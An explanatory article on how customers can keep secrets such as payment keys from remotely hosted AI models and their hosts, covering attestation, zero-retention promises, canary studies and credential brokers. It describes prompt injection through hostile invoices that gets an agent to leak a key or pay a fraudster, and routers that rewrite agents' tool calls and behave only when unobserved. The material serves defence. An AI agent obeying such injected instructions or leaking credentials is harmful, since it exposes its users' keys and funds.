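# Keeping secrets from a model on someone else's machine: what attestation, custody and key release can assure

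## What it means for a model not to hold a secret, and what attestation proves

Most users of large AI models do not own the machines that run them. Everything a customer sends to a model arrives on servers that the provider owns or rents from a cloud company. Customers also have secrets, such as passwords, signing keys and private documents, that should not reach those servers. Secret non-possession means that a given party, either the model or its host, does not hold a given secret and cannot derive it. The host is the machine that runs the model, together with whoever administers it. A customer cannot confirm secret non-possession by studying the model's answers. The tools for assuring it come from computer security. They are services that keep a key and use it on someone else's behalf, and processors that sign evidence of which program they are running.

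Suppose a company lets a remotely hosted agent pay its suppliers. An agent is a language model running in a loop with software that carries out the model's instructions. A payment goes through when it is signed with the company's payment key, and anyone with a copy of that key can sign payments from anywhere until the company replaces it. The company therefore wants the agent to make payments without the key ever reaching the model. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase sells wallets for AI agents and promises on its product page, *Agentic Wallets*, that private keys never enter the agent's prompt or reach the language model. It also offers caps on what an agent can spend per session and per transaction.

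A promise like that can mean that the key is not in the model's context, that the host does not have the key, or that neither of them can spend the money. People often confuse these meanings, but asking where the key is quickly shows how they differ.

### The model, the host and the use of a key

A model works from its context, the text it is given, which includes instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the results of earlier actions. Its weights, the numbers set during training, can also contain secrets that were in the training data. Weights that date from last year can't contain a payment key that the company generated last week, so the model can repeat the key only if it has appeared in the context. If it has, a fraudulent supplier who hides instructions in an invoice may get the model to repeat it.

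The context is data in the host's memory. Cloud companies usually divide a server among customers with a hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical machine. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that an ordinary hypervisor can read and write all of a virtual machine's memory. Background checks and access audits restrain the staff but do not remove this access. As a result, Biderman, Narayan and Ré write in *Mind the Trust Gap*, chat users' messages are held in the cloud as plain text that someone there could inspect or store.

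For *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), researchers put random identifiers into prompts, copied the serving program's memory immediately after each answer, and searched it for the identifiers. In three runs they found 13 or 14 readable copies of every prompt, and old prompts survived later requests. The number of copies is specific to the one system they tested, but the exposure is more general because any ordinary server must hold a prompt in memory to process it. Deleting the text would not be enough, because servers also keep intermediate results in a KV cache to avoid processing the whole prompt again for each new word. According to *Shadow in the Cache* (2025), entries in that cache correspond one by one to the pieces of the user's text, which gives a provider the material to reconstruct it. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), summarising earlier work,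 reports that the cache of a single layer of the model is enough to do this.

An ordinary host can read whatever the model reads and add whatever it likes to the context. The provider's software assembles the context for each request, so the provider can insert instructions, retrieved documents or any key it holds. Signed records of the traffic do not rule this out. *AEX* (2026) proposes such records for AI services, but its list of non-goals includes proving that there were no hidden prompts or hidden retrieval.

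This links the first two questions, but only in one direction. If the model on an ordinary host has the payment key, the host has it too, but the host can have the key when the model does not. Commonly, the key sits in a configuration file on the server, and when the model requests a payment, a small program running beside it reads the key and signs. The company then has only the host's assurance that the key has stayed out of the model's context.

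Keeping the key off the host altogether doesn't control how it is used. Coinbase's *Security*, a page of technical documentation, describes a service that authenticates each request, signs it in an isolated environment, and returns the signed result. The key never leaves that environment in readable form, so the agent can pay without the model or its host having the key. But the agent can still pay the wrong party, because a fraudulent supplier doesn't need the key if it can use a persuasive invoice to get the agent to request the payment.

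Keeping the payment key from the agent still reduces the company's risk. A thief with a copy of the key can empty the account without the agent, whereas someone who has only fooled the agent gets what the spending caps allow, for as long as the company lets the agent make requests. But the signing service has to recognise its customers, and in Coinbase's design a business identifies itself with another private key, the Wallet Secret. If the model's host holds the Wallet Secret, it can request payments at will, within the caps, without having the payment key. The company then has to ask the same questions about the Wallet Secret as it asked about the payment key.

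### Trusted hardware and its signed evidence

The signing service is also a program on a machine the company does not own. If it ran on an ordinary server, the company would have moved its key from one administrator's reach to another's. A trusted execution environment (TEE), which engineers often call an enclave, is meant to prevent this. It is a region of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory the host's administrator should be unable to read or change.

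AMD's version, SEV-SNP, protects whole virtual machines. Asad and colleagues describe how it works. A small separate processor on the chip generates an encryption key for each virtual machine and never gives that key to the hypervisor. The memory controller encrypts data going to the memory chips and decrypts it on return, so the hypervisor sees only ciphertext. Further checks on each memory access detect attempts to swap, replay or remap the contents. The hypervisor still decides when the virtual machine runs and can switch it off. A hostile host could therefore stop the company's payments, but should not be able to copy the key that signs them.

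A TEE can hold the model as well as the key, which keeps the host's administrator from reading either. The model still works on unencrypted text, as Biderman and colleagues point out about their own prototype, so it would have any key placed in its context even though the administrator could not read that key.

Isolation does not tell the company, sitting elsewhere, which program is inside, or whether there is a TEE at all. Remote attestation supplies that evidence: hardware signs a description of what is running, and a distant party checks it. The description centres on a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration loaded into the TEE. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, computed so that any change to the data gives a different result and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same one. SEV-SNP builds its measurement one page of memory at a time while the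 virtual machine is loading:

new hash = SHA-384(old hash, SHA-384(page contents), page address, page type, permissions)

Each step takes in the result of the previous one, so changing one byte of one page changes the final value, as does loading the same pages in a different order or at different addresses. The measurement typically covers the firmware, the operating system kernel, the initial file system, the start-up settings and the processor's starting state. It does not cover files read from disk later or code that the machine downloads once it is running. If the payment program is downloaded or read from disk later, the measurement covers the system that loaded it but does not directly cover the program. Intel's equivalent technology, TDX, has extra registers for components loaded after the start, which AMD's lacks, according to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025).

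The signed document that carries the measurement is called a quote (Intel's term; AMD calls it an attestation report and Amazon an attestation document). A quote also has room for data that the program supplies, 64 bytes on AMD and Intel hardware, and the nonce goes there. A nonce is an unpredictable number that the checking party picks for one occasion. Without it, a host could store a quote made while the right program was running and present it later while running a different one. AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* likewise says that the nonce lets a service confirm that it is dealing with a live machine and not with an impersonator reusing an old document.

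*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the parties to attestation. It is part of the work on Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence against a policy, and a relying party uses the verdict to make a decision. In the payment example, the TEE with the signing program is the attester and the company is the relying party. The verifier can be a separate service. It can give its verdict to the attester, which presents it to relying parties like a passport, or the relying party can send it the evidence, as an employer does with a background check. One party can also be both verifier and relying party. The company has good reason to run the verifier itself, because if the provider whose machine is in question does the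 checking, the company is back to taking the provider's word.

### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose the company is about to give its payment key to a signing program in a TEE on someone else's server. Handing over a key on the basis of such a check is called key release. The basic exchange works as follows.

1. The company's software picks a fresh nonce, *n*, and sends it to the program.
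2. The program generates a pair of encryption keys. The private half stays inside the TEE. The program asks the hardware for a quote and supplies *n* and a hash of the public half, H(*pk*).
3. The hardware adds the measurement, *m*, and signs everything together: quote = Sign(*m*, *n*, H(*pk*)). The program sends back the quote and *pk*.
4. The company's software checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer, that *m* is the hash it expects, that *n* is the number it just sent, and that *pk* matches the hash in the quote.
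5. If every check passes, it encrypts the payment key so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it, and sends it. If any check fails, it sends nothing.

The company's software checks the signature by following a chain of certificates. On AMD hardware, the signing key derives from secrets that the factory fuses into each chip, combined with the versions of the chip's firmware. AMD certifies that key with an intermediate key, and certifies the intermediate key with a root key that the company's software already has. The company also needs the expected hash, which it ideally computes itself after building the program from source code.

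Real verifiers check more than this. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* adds a check on the security level of the platform's firmware and related components, since an old version may have known vulnerabilities. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, also reject any TEE running in debugging mode. They emphasize the order of events. Some services let a client send its data first and verify a receipt afterwards, but by then a dishonest server has already read the data, so a late check does almost nothing to protect a payment key.

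The exchange depends on the public key in step 2. A quote without it would establish that the right program is running somewhere, but the company's connection might end in a different program on the same machine. Because the signed document includes the hash of *pk*, the company knows that only the program described in the quote can decrypt data encrypted to *pk*, as long as the private key never leaves that program.

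The nonce shows that a quote is fresh only in the sense that the hardware signed it after the company asked. The facts inside the quote may be older. On SEV-SNP, the measurement dates from when the virtual machine started. Birkholz and colleagues add that the attester's state may change immediately after it produces its evidence. A verifier can shorten the time since the last evidence by asking again, but cannot eliminate it.

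### What a valid quote leaves open

When every check passes, the company knows that genuine hardware from a known manufacturer produced the quote, that a particular program started inside the TEE, and that a particular public key belongs to that program. A program can also add information to the quote. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), the program includes a hash of its input and output, so that a verifier can tie a particular answer to particular public code. All of this depends on the manufacturer having kept its keys safe and built its chips properly. Sometimes the manufacturer is the cloud company. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* identifies Amazon's own hypervisor as the component that attests to AWS's enclaves, and Amazon signs the attestation documents. Coinbase's signing service runs on those enclaves, and its documentation says that Amazon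 cannot reach the keys. Attestation gives a customer of that service good evidence that Coinbase's administrators cannot reach the keys, but much weaker evidence that Amazon cannot.

A valid quote does not establish that the program is benign. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior", since the hardware will measure a program with a back door as accurately as any other. The measurement becomes useful when somebody has read the source code and can rebuild it to get the same hash. This is not always possible. Biderman and colleagues ran their private chat demonstration on a Microsoft Azure virtual machine containing closed-source code, and they say their users had to trust Azure as a result. Even a program without bugs or back doors can do the wrong thing with a bad request. The company's signing program may sign a payment to a fraudster because the agent requested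 it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes attestation for AI systems that score grant applications, and says that it does not certify a good decision.

A quote also doesn't establish where the machine is, because, as Rezabek and colleagues point out, it covers the processor and the software it launched but not their location. A chip can produce an equally valid quote in a guarded data centre or in the operator's garage. Location matters because TEE makers don't promise to withstand active physical tampering, so the company is relying on whoever has physical possession of the server not to tamper with it.

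The protection also stops at the edge of the TEE. Once data leaves, only ordinary encryption protects it, and only until it reaches a party that can decrypt it. Xie and colleagues, for example, built a relay that passes an agent's requests to a commercial model provider. The relay runs in a TEE, the client verifies it before sending anything, and the relay's host sees only ciphertext. But the provider uses an ordinary server, which receives every request in plain text. If a request contained the payment key, the relay's quote would pass every check and the model would still have the key.

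## Models on ordinary hosted services, and what planted secrets revealed

Suppose an employee pastes a configuration file containing the payment key into a request. The provider then has the key at least until it answers, and may keep it afterwards. If the model runs on an unattested host, meaning one that gives no hardware-signed evidence of the code it is running, the company cannot find out whether the key was kept by testing the service. It will learn that somebody kept the key only if somebody uses it. Researchers have therefore planted fake secrets in requests to these services and waited to see whether anyone used them.

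### Why no test can show that a host has forgotten a secret

For any honest host, H, that answers each request and then deletes it, we can imagine a second host, H′, that runs the same model with the same software and hardware but also writes a copy of each request to a disk the client does not know about. H′ never uses the copies.

Call everything the client can observe its view: the messages it sends, the replies it gets and the time each reply takes. H and H′ give the same replies or, where the model picks its words partly at random, the same replies with the same probabilities. Copying need not slow H′ down, because the hypervisor or another machine on the network can do it while the model is working. The client's view therefore follows the same probability distribution with either host. Any test the client applies can depend only on its view, so

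Pr(test accepts H) = Pr(test accepts H′)

H and H′ respond alike to every question, so a test that accepts H 99% of the time also accepts H′ 99% of the time, and a stricter test would reject both equally often. Running the test for a year, or choosing each question based on the last answer, doesn't change this.

H′ is also easy to build, because an ordinary server already has readable copies of each prompt in memory and H′ only has to save one.

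The argument assumes that H′ has somewhere to store the copies. A client could in principle make a small device overwrite a secret by sending it enough random data to fill its whole memory and asking for all of it back. That requires knowing how much memory the device has, and no customer knows how much storage a cloud company has. The argument also assumes that the client's only evidence about the host is the host's replies. Attestation changes this by also giving the client a quote.

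The company also can't conclude that the provider's model lacks a key just because the company never sent the provider that key. Suppose a thief took the payment key from a contractor's laptop and sold it to the host. The host could answer every request exactly as H does while running a second copy of the model with the stolen key in its context. The client sees only the first copy's replies, so its view is again the same. A less careful host might put the key in the context of the model the client is talking to and instruct that model never to mention it. This could change the replies a little, but the client doesn't know what they would otherwise have been.

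Asking the model doesn't help either, unless it recites the key correctly, which shows that it has the key. A model can't see its host's disks, so its answer can't show whether the host keeps copies. It can report on its own context, but the host may have instructed it to deny having the key, and can replace the answer before sending it. The model may also falsely claim to have the key.

However, a secret is safe from a model, wherever the model runs, if somebody generated it at random and never disclosed it to anyone who could pass it on. Suppose the company generates a 256-bit key on its own device and lets nothing leave the device except signatures and the matching public key. A host that makes *N* guesses finds the key with probability at most *N*/2²⁵⁶. A trillion guesses a second since the Big Bang would give it a chance of less than one in 10⁴⁷. The host can see the signatures and the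 public key, so the company also relies on the usual assumption behind digital signatures, that nobody can compute the private key from them.

In this case, the company gets its assurance from the key's history and doesn't have to examine the model. But few secrets have such a clean history. A password that an employee made up isn't random, and a private document has usually passed through email and backups. The key that the employee pasted into a request no longer qualifies either, though the company can replace it with one that does.

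### What a promise of zero retention adds

Once a secret has reached a provider, customers mostly rely on contracts to protect it. The strongest common promise is zero data retention (ZDR). In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request, and that its staff cannot review them. It makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review.

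The meaning of "retention" varies. OpenRouter, which gives developers a single interface to models from many providers, defines zero retention as no routine storage after processing, with a similar exception. It does not count a prompt cache held in memory as retention, so a provider can keep a customer's text in memory after answering, to reduce the computation needed for the next request, and still qualify as zero-retention.

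A customer who switches on zero retention at OpenRouter is choosing providers by their stated policies, which OpenRouter takes from the providers' own terms. According to its documentation, *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)*, the smaller gateway Tangle excludes independent operators from zero-retention routing because they report for themselves which provider they use and Tangle cannot verify their reports.

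Providers also have reasons to want the data. OpenAI argues that some serious misuse becomes visible only across several interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was testing a system that would look for such patterns and send the company a narrow safety signal without the prompts. The stored data would stay on the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI under encryption keys the customer controls. That would limit what OpenAI can read later, but the model still has to process each request in plain text to answer it.

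Under a contract, the customer can sue or leave if they find out that the provider broke its promise, which gives the provider a reason to keep it. An auditor can inspect settings and storage that no client sees, and so has a better chance of telling H from H′. But an auditor looks at particular systems on particular days, and the provider can change those systems the day after. For a large company with a reputation to lose and employees who might talk, these pressures may well be enough to make a promise believable. But they don't let the customer verify it, and they have little effect on a provider that expects never to be caught.

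### Planted credentials in the routers

Researchers can plant canaries, fake secrets whose use reveals that someone has read them, to catch some hosts that misuse what they read. An access key for Amazon's cloud, AWS, works well because the account's owner can see when somebody tries to use it.

The first large study of this kind looked at routers, services that receive a customer's request, choose a company to run the model, pass the request on and return the reply. Routers range from well-known businesses to much less respectable ones. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes one of the latter, with 881 users, that collects AWS accounts with free bonus credits and resells access to Anthropic's models at 5–15% of the official price. Researchers at the identity security company Okta pointed out that the operator of such a service can read every prompt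 because it has to forward them.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. They bought the paid routers through the marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted on Shopify, and collected the free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the researchers registered an account on each router, ran a coding agent through it in an isolated environment, and executed every tool call that came back. A tool call is an instruction from the model that the agent's software carries out, such as a command to install a program. A router can rewrite a tool call on its way back to the customer, because no provider signs its replies in a way that would expose the change.

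Nine routers, one paid and eight free, injected malicious code. Seventeen touched AWS credentials that the researchers had planted as canaries. One router took cryptocurrency from a wallet after receiving its private key, which is what the company in the payment example fears.

Liu and colleagues give the 17 as a share of all the routers they tested, but Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* places them all in the free set, as does Crosley. That would make the rate 17 in 400, or about 4%. This doesn't show that paid routers are safe, because neither account specifies whether they handled the same canary credentials. Even if they did, a group of 28 routers that misbehaved at the free routers' rate would show no hits about 30% of the time.

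Two of the malicious routers avoided attention by acting only under certain conditions. One behaved normally for 50 requests before it began changing instructions. The other acted only in sessions where the agent ran commands without asking for approval. Crosley adds that it also acted only on projects written in the programming languages Rust or Go. A customer who tried either router for an afternoon would probably have seen nothing wrong.

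Liu and colleagues also ran two "poisoning" studies to find out whether a router run in good faith could still expose its customers. In one, a leaked OpenAI key was used to generate 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process) with the model GPT-5.4 and to run more than seven sessions of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In the other, the researchers set up weakly secured routers as decoys. VPNCentral's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data* reports that the decoys ran on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses and attracted about 40,000 unauthorized access attempts. They processed about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials in 440 Codex sessions, 401 of which were running commands without human approval. Traffic can evidently reach a stranger's machine because someone along the way wanted cheap capacity, and the developers whose credentials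 were exposed had presumably never heard of the decoys.

The paper evaluates three defences for customers: a gate that blocks any action its policy doesn't permit, a screen for unusual replies, and an append-only log. These can limit the damage from a rewritten tool call or help to trace it. None can detect a router that copies a request and passes it on unchanged, because the customer can't distinguish it from an honest router, just as they can't distinguish H′ from H.

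Routers are only intermediaries, so these results apply only in part to the hosts that run models. A host has the same opportunity to misuse secrets, because it reads the same plain text. But the rates found among routers can't be applied to hosts, because free routers advertised in public communities are a poor sample of companies that own data centres and sign contracts with businesses. A customer can also avoid a router by buying directly from the provider, or use an attested relay that hides requests from its own operator, but in either case a host still has to run the model.

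### HD Moore's campaign against model providers

Later in 2026, a much larger experiment extended the method to the model providers. Between July and November, a team under HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos, sent nearly two million prompts containing canaries to AI services. Dragos published the results on November 19. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* summarizes the findings as compromised providers, resellers with access to prompts, and broken privacy commitments.

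Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* describes a team that put a one-time web address, a fake login and a real AWS key to an empty account in each prompt. None of these existed anywhere else, so when someone used one, the team knew which prompt had leaked and by which route. The team worked out the routes by studying the images that services fetched and the error messages that passed back through several systems. They mapped roughly 2,000 routes, hundreds of which included a system they could not identify.

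The clearest evidence of theft came from the AWS keys. Attackers copied requests from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the worst of these cases, they took about 200 keys in the second half of October, tried some within hours, and then made tens of thousands of calls to AWS. They searched for cloud storage and tried to give themselves more access. The attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since the providers were processing them alongside the planted prompts.

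Resellers on a marketplace for AI services could also view and keep customers' prompts. Cybernews notes that they did this with standard logging features, without exploiting a vulnerability or bypassing any of the platform's controls.

The most disputed findings concern MiniMax, a Chinese company that develops AI models and also runs them for customers. Moore named the company to Reuters, whose story The Standard ran as *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*. Someone or something using a Singapore internet connection repeatedly opened the planted links two to three days after Dragos sent them, even when the request asked that its data not be stored. Sentinel Assam's *Chinese AI Services Spark Security Concerns Over Confidential Data Access* reports that this happened with nearly two-thirds of the privacy-restricted requests sent to MiniMax's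 models.

A canary alone shows only that someone along a route read the prompt. Moore narrowed down where by comparing routes. The pattern appeared when a request went on to MiniMax's cloud but not when other companies ran MiniMax's models on their own machines, so the cause was very probably at MiniMax, not in the models.

MiniMax replied that its security system had collected links from messages and automatically opened some of them to check for threats. It denied keeping full conversations and said it had deleted the stored links and stopped the practice. This explanation fits the regular visits from Singapore, but it fits less well with a link that appeared in a chat channel on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging platform, 24 days after the prompt containing it was sent. Three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened that link within two minutes. Dragos also saw attempts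 to download private code repositories mentioned in requests to MiniMax, though it is unclear who made them or whether they obtained anything. MiniMax's public statement did not address the Feishu chat or the attempted downloads.

OpenRouter responded to the campaign by removing three providers, and said it had found no evidence of a breach of its own systems. It also withdrew the zero-retention label, in some cases as a precaution, from 125 endpoints (the addresses to which it sends requests for particular models). It notified customers who might be affected and adopted canary tests of its own.

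Sources disagree on which three providers OpenRouter removed. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names Together AI, Phala and Novita, citing OpenRouter's statement and the security news site BleepingComputer. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the removed providers, and that the disclosures from Together AI, Phala and Novita aren't linked to the removals. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, says they were "apparently" Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. Phala is on both lists, and Miller found that OpenRouter's traffic to it stopped after November 11. ENTER.CO says Atlas Cloud withdrew its models voluntarily.

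Whichever providers OpenRouter removed, the first three companies all published explanations, which ENTER.CO summarizes:

| Company | What it disclosed | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts | Prompts from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker compromised a server that handled requests for a DeepSeek model, and took application credentials | October 21–22, possibly until November 8 |
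| Novita | A routing error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service | May 28 to November 11 |

Atlas Cloud, a US company, had also been forwarding requests to MiniMax. It told Reuters that it had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore so that customers' data would not go to China. It has since stopped forwarding requests and advised customers of three MiniMax models to treat any secret they had submitted as exposed.

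The evidence therefore confirms a breach in only some of these cases. Together AI and Phala both acknowledge that an outsider got in. Phala advertises that it runs models in TEEs, but according to Miller the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At Novita, a mistake sent data to a company its customers had not chosen. Dragos counted three providers that had data stolen, but Novita reported no intrusion, so the companies in the table may not be the three that Dragos meant. At MiniMax, somebody stored and opened links from requests marked for no retention. The company admits this, but its admission covers only the links. There is no proof that anyone there misused customers' data.

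The campaign shows that zero-retention terms failed for real traffic over several months, and that in the worst cases the provider itself didn't know. A customer can hardly use a contract to hold a provider to account for a theft that neither of them has noticed, and here both found out because an outsider had planted canaries. The campaign doesn't support an estimate of how often AI providers in general leak secrets and, as Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* observes, it doesn't show that all of them disclose their conversations.

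### How much a silent canary is worth

When someone uses a canary, that is strong evidence that they got it from somewhere along its route, because the secret was unique and unguessable. The main alternative explanations are a leak on the researchers' own side and, for web links, an automatic scanner like the one MiniMax described. A scanner might also test an AWS key, but it would have no reason to make thousands of calls with it.

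The inference from silence is much weaker. Suppose a host uses each secret it reads with probability *q*, independently of the others. The probability that *n* canaries all stay silent is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a host uses one secret in a hundred, a client that plants a hundred canaries has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of detecting nothing. To bring that chance below 5%, the client needs about 300 canaries, or about 3,000 if the host uses one secret in a thousand. If Dragos had spread its two million prompts evenly over its 2,000 routes, each route would have received about 1,000, and a host that used one secret in a thousand would still have had about a 37% chance of going unnoticed.

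Silent canaries are some evidence that a host is not careless. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its provider uses one secret in a hundred, and that otherwise the provider is honest. After a hundred canaries stay silent, the company should lower that estimate to about 4%. If the 10% chance is instead that the provider copies everything but has not used any of it, then *q* is zero and silence is certain, so the estimate should stay at 10% however many canaries the company plants. This host is H′ again, and it may be keeping the copies until one is worth more to it than its reputation.

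The formula also overstates the client's assurance, because it assumes that all secrets are equally likely to be used and that the host behaves the same way throughout. A thief can check cryptocurrency wallet balances on the public ledger and skip the nearly empty wallets, which would make *q* lower for canaries than for the keys that matter. Theft also comes in bursts. Phala's attacker was active for two days in October, or perhaps for a few weeks, and canaries planted in September would have given the company no warning. A stolen canary may also go unused for a long time. Someone opened some of Dragos's links months after the only request that contained them.

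Canaries take little effort to plant, and a company that puts a few among the documents its agent reads has a reasonable chance of discovering an ordinary thief early enough to replace its real keys. But even if no canary is used for a long time, that is not a reason to start putting real keys in prompts.

### Which model is answering

Customers also have trouble checking which model they are getting. A reseller can advertise an expensive model and deliver a cheaper one, a risk that Okta's researchers also mentioned for services like Poison Claude. *Half the 'AI APIs' You're Buying Are Lying to You* (gogoduck912, 2026) describes a March 2026 audit in which six researchers examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. By that account, 45.83% of the services failed a test of the model's identity.

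Tests of this kind fingerprint a model by sending it chosen prompts and comparing the replies with those of the genuine model. Substitution is easier for a client to detect than the copying of secrets, because a different model gives different replies, which changes what the client sees. But a tester needs on the order of 10,000 requests to detect that some reply appears 51% of the time instead of 50%, so a close imitation, such as a compressed version of the same model, can take many requests to catch. A reseller can also use the genuine model for any request that looks like a test and the cheaper one for the rest. The router that waited for 50 requests before misbehaving used a similar tactic.

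Passing the test wouldn't show where the model is running either. When Novita's routing error sent requests to MiniMax, customers who asked for a MiniMax model got one, so a fingerprint would have matched even though their prompts went to a company they hadn't chosen.

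## Credential brokers that keep keys away from the model

The company can't find out what an unattested host does with a payment key, but it can keep the key off that host by using a credential broker, a separate service that holds the key and uses it at the agent's request. Coinbase's signing service is one example. Researchers and AI companies have built others for passwords, access tokens and API keys (strings that a program sends with each request to identify itself to a web service).

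A broker can keep a key from both the model and its host, as long as the host doesn't also run the broker. It protects less well against misuse of the key, because a manipulated agent can still send it requests that use the key.

### Four places to keep the payment key

No standard scale describes how far a secret is from a model, but the published designs fall into a rough order of four secret custody tiers:

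- Tier 0: the key is in the prompt.
- Tier 1: the key is in the agent's files, or in its environment variables (settings that a program receives from the operating system when it starts).
- Tier 2: the key is in a credential broker outside the agent.
- Tier 3: the key is in hardware that signs with it but never exports it.

*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) lists three ways of storing keys in software, all of which leave the key readable in memory at some point. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) grades agents' keys on a scale from AL0, for keys in ordinary software, to AL3, for keys in a TEE that also isolates the agent's code. Neither the list nor the scale covers a key in the prompt.

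The employee who pasted a configuration file into a request put the payment key at tier 0. The session transcript, which records everything the model read and wrote, then contains the key in plain text. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* that copies may also end up in logs, the agent's long-term memory and code the agent writes.

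Tier 1 is very common. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside services. In that analysis, 88% of the servers needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. In *Caging the Agents*, Maiti (2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One had 12 API keys in its start-up file, and another had all its credentials in a file that any program on the machine could read.

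A key at tier 1 starts outside the prompt but can easily end up there, because the agent's software adds the output of each command to the model's context. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) gives the example of an agent that listed a computer's running programs while debugging. One line of the list contained an API key, which stayed in the text sent to the provider from then on. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) examined 17,022 skills (add-on packages for agents) and found credential leaks in 520 of them. Debugging messages accounted for 73.5% of the problems. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes agents whose software logs every tool call, including any credentials in it. The agent can repeat those credentials much later, when a user asks for help with a fault and it reads the log.

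A dishonest host controls what the agent's software receives as the model's instructions, so it can send a command to print the file that contains the key. Unless somebody reviews each command, the agent will run this one and send back the result. Storing the payment key on the company's own computer therefore doesn't keep it from the model's host if the agent can read the file.

Other software on the computer can also steal credentials. According to Ganesan, malicious versions of the programming tool Nx in 2025 used AI tools already installed on developers' machines to search for credentials, and collected 2,349 of them from 1,079 machines.

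A company can try to filter secrets out of the text it sends to the provider. Xia and Park built a filter that swaps each secret for a fake value in the same format and restores the real one when the agent runs a command locally. In their tests, a simpler filter that used labelled placeholders let through 23.5% of 852 planted credentials, because some keys were split up or embedded in other text. Their own filter, which also tracks variants of each secret, let none through. They don't promise it will find every secret, and they assume the provider runs the model honestly, though it may keep what it reads. A dishonest provider could instruct the agent to scramble the key before printing it.

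At tier 2, the broker holds the key, so the agent cannot print it. The administrator of the broker's machine can still copy the key unless the broker runs in a TEE, as Coinbase's does. The hardware at tier 3 has no command for exporting the key, but it suits only keys that sign or decrypt. A password or an API key has to leave the hardware because it must be sent to the service.

The table shows what happens to the payment key at each tier, assuming the model runs on a provider's ordinary server and the company runs everything else.

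| Where the key is | Who could copy it | Who could misuse it | What a stolen transcript would contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0: prompt | The model's host, and anyone who gets the model to repeat it | Anyone with a copy, from anywhere | The key |
| Tier 1: agent's files or environment | Other programs on the machine, and anyone who can get the agent to read the key out, including the model's host | Anyone with a copy, from anywhere, and anyone who can manipulate the agent | The key, if any command printed it |
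| Tier 2: broker | The administrator of the broker's machine, unless the broker is in a TEE | That administrator, and anyone who can manipulate the agent, within the broker's limits | Payment requests and replies, and the key only if a reply repeated it |
| Tier 3: hardware | Nobody, unless they can break the hardware | Anyone who can manipulate the agent or otherwise reach the hardware, within the limits set by the software in front of it | Payment requests and signatures |

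### How a brokered call works

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that runs on the same machine as the agent but as a separate process. If the company used such a broker to pay an invoice, a call would go roughly as follows.

1. The agent's software opens a session. The broker gets the caller's identity from the operating system, so the agent can't simply claim to be another program.
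2. The agent names the service it wants to use and the kind of action, such as a payment through the company's bank. It doesn't supply a key.
3. The broker checks its policy and, if the policy allows the action, issues a handle that works only in this session, for a limited time and a limited number of calls. For some actions it first asks a person to approve.
4. The agent sends the handle with the payment details, a sequence number, a nonce and the time. The broker rejects anything it has seen before.
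5. The broker checks the address, the size of the request and the form of its contents, and refuses any login details that the agent has added. It then attaches the real credential, or signs the payment if the credential is a signing key, and sends the request.
6. The broker removes any credentials that it finds in the reply, gives the rest to the agent, and records the call in a log designed to reveal tampering.

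The broker can enforce all this without the model's cooperation, but step 5 checks only the format of the request's contents. It can require the amount to be a number and the account to have the right number of digits. A correctly formatted request to pay a fraudster would still pass, so the company's policy needs stricter rules, such as a list of approved suppliers' accounts.

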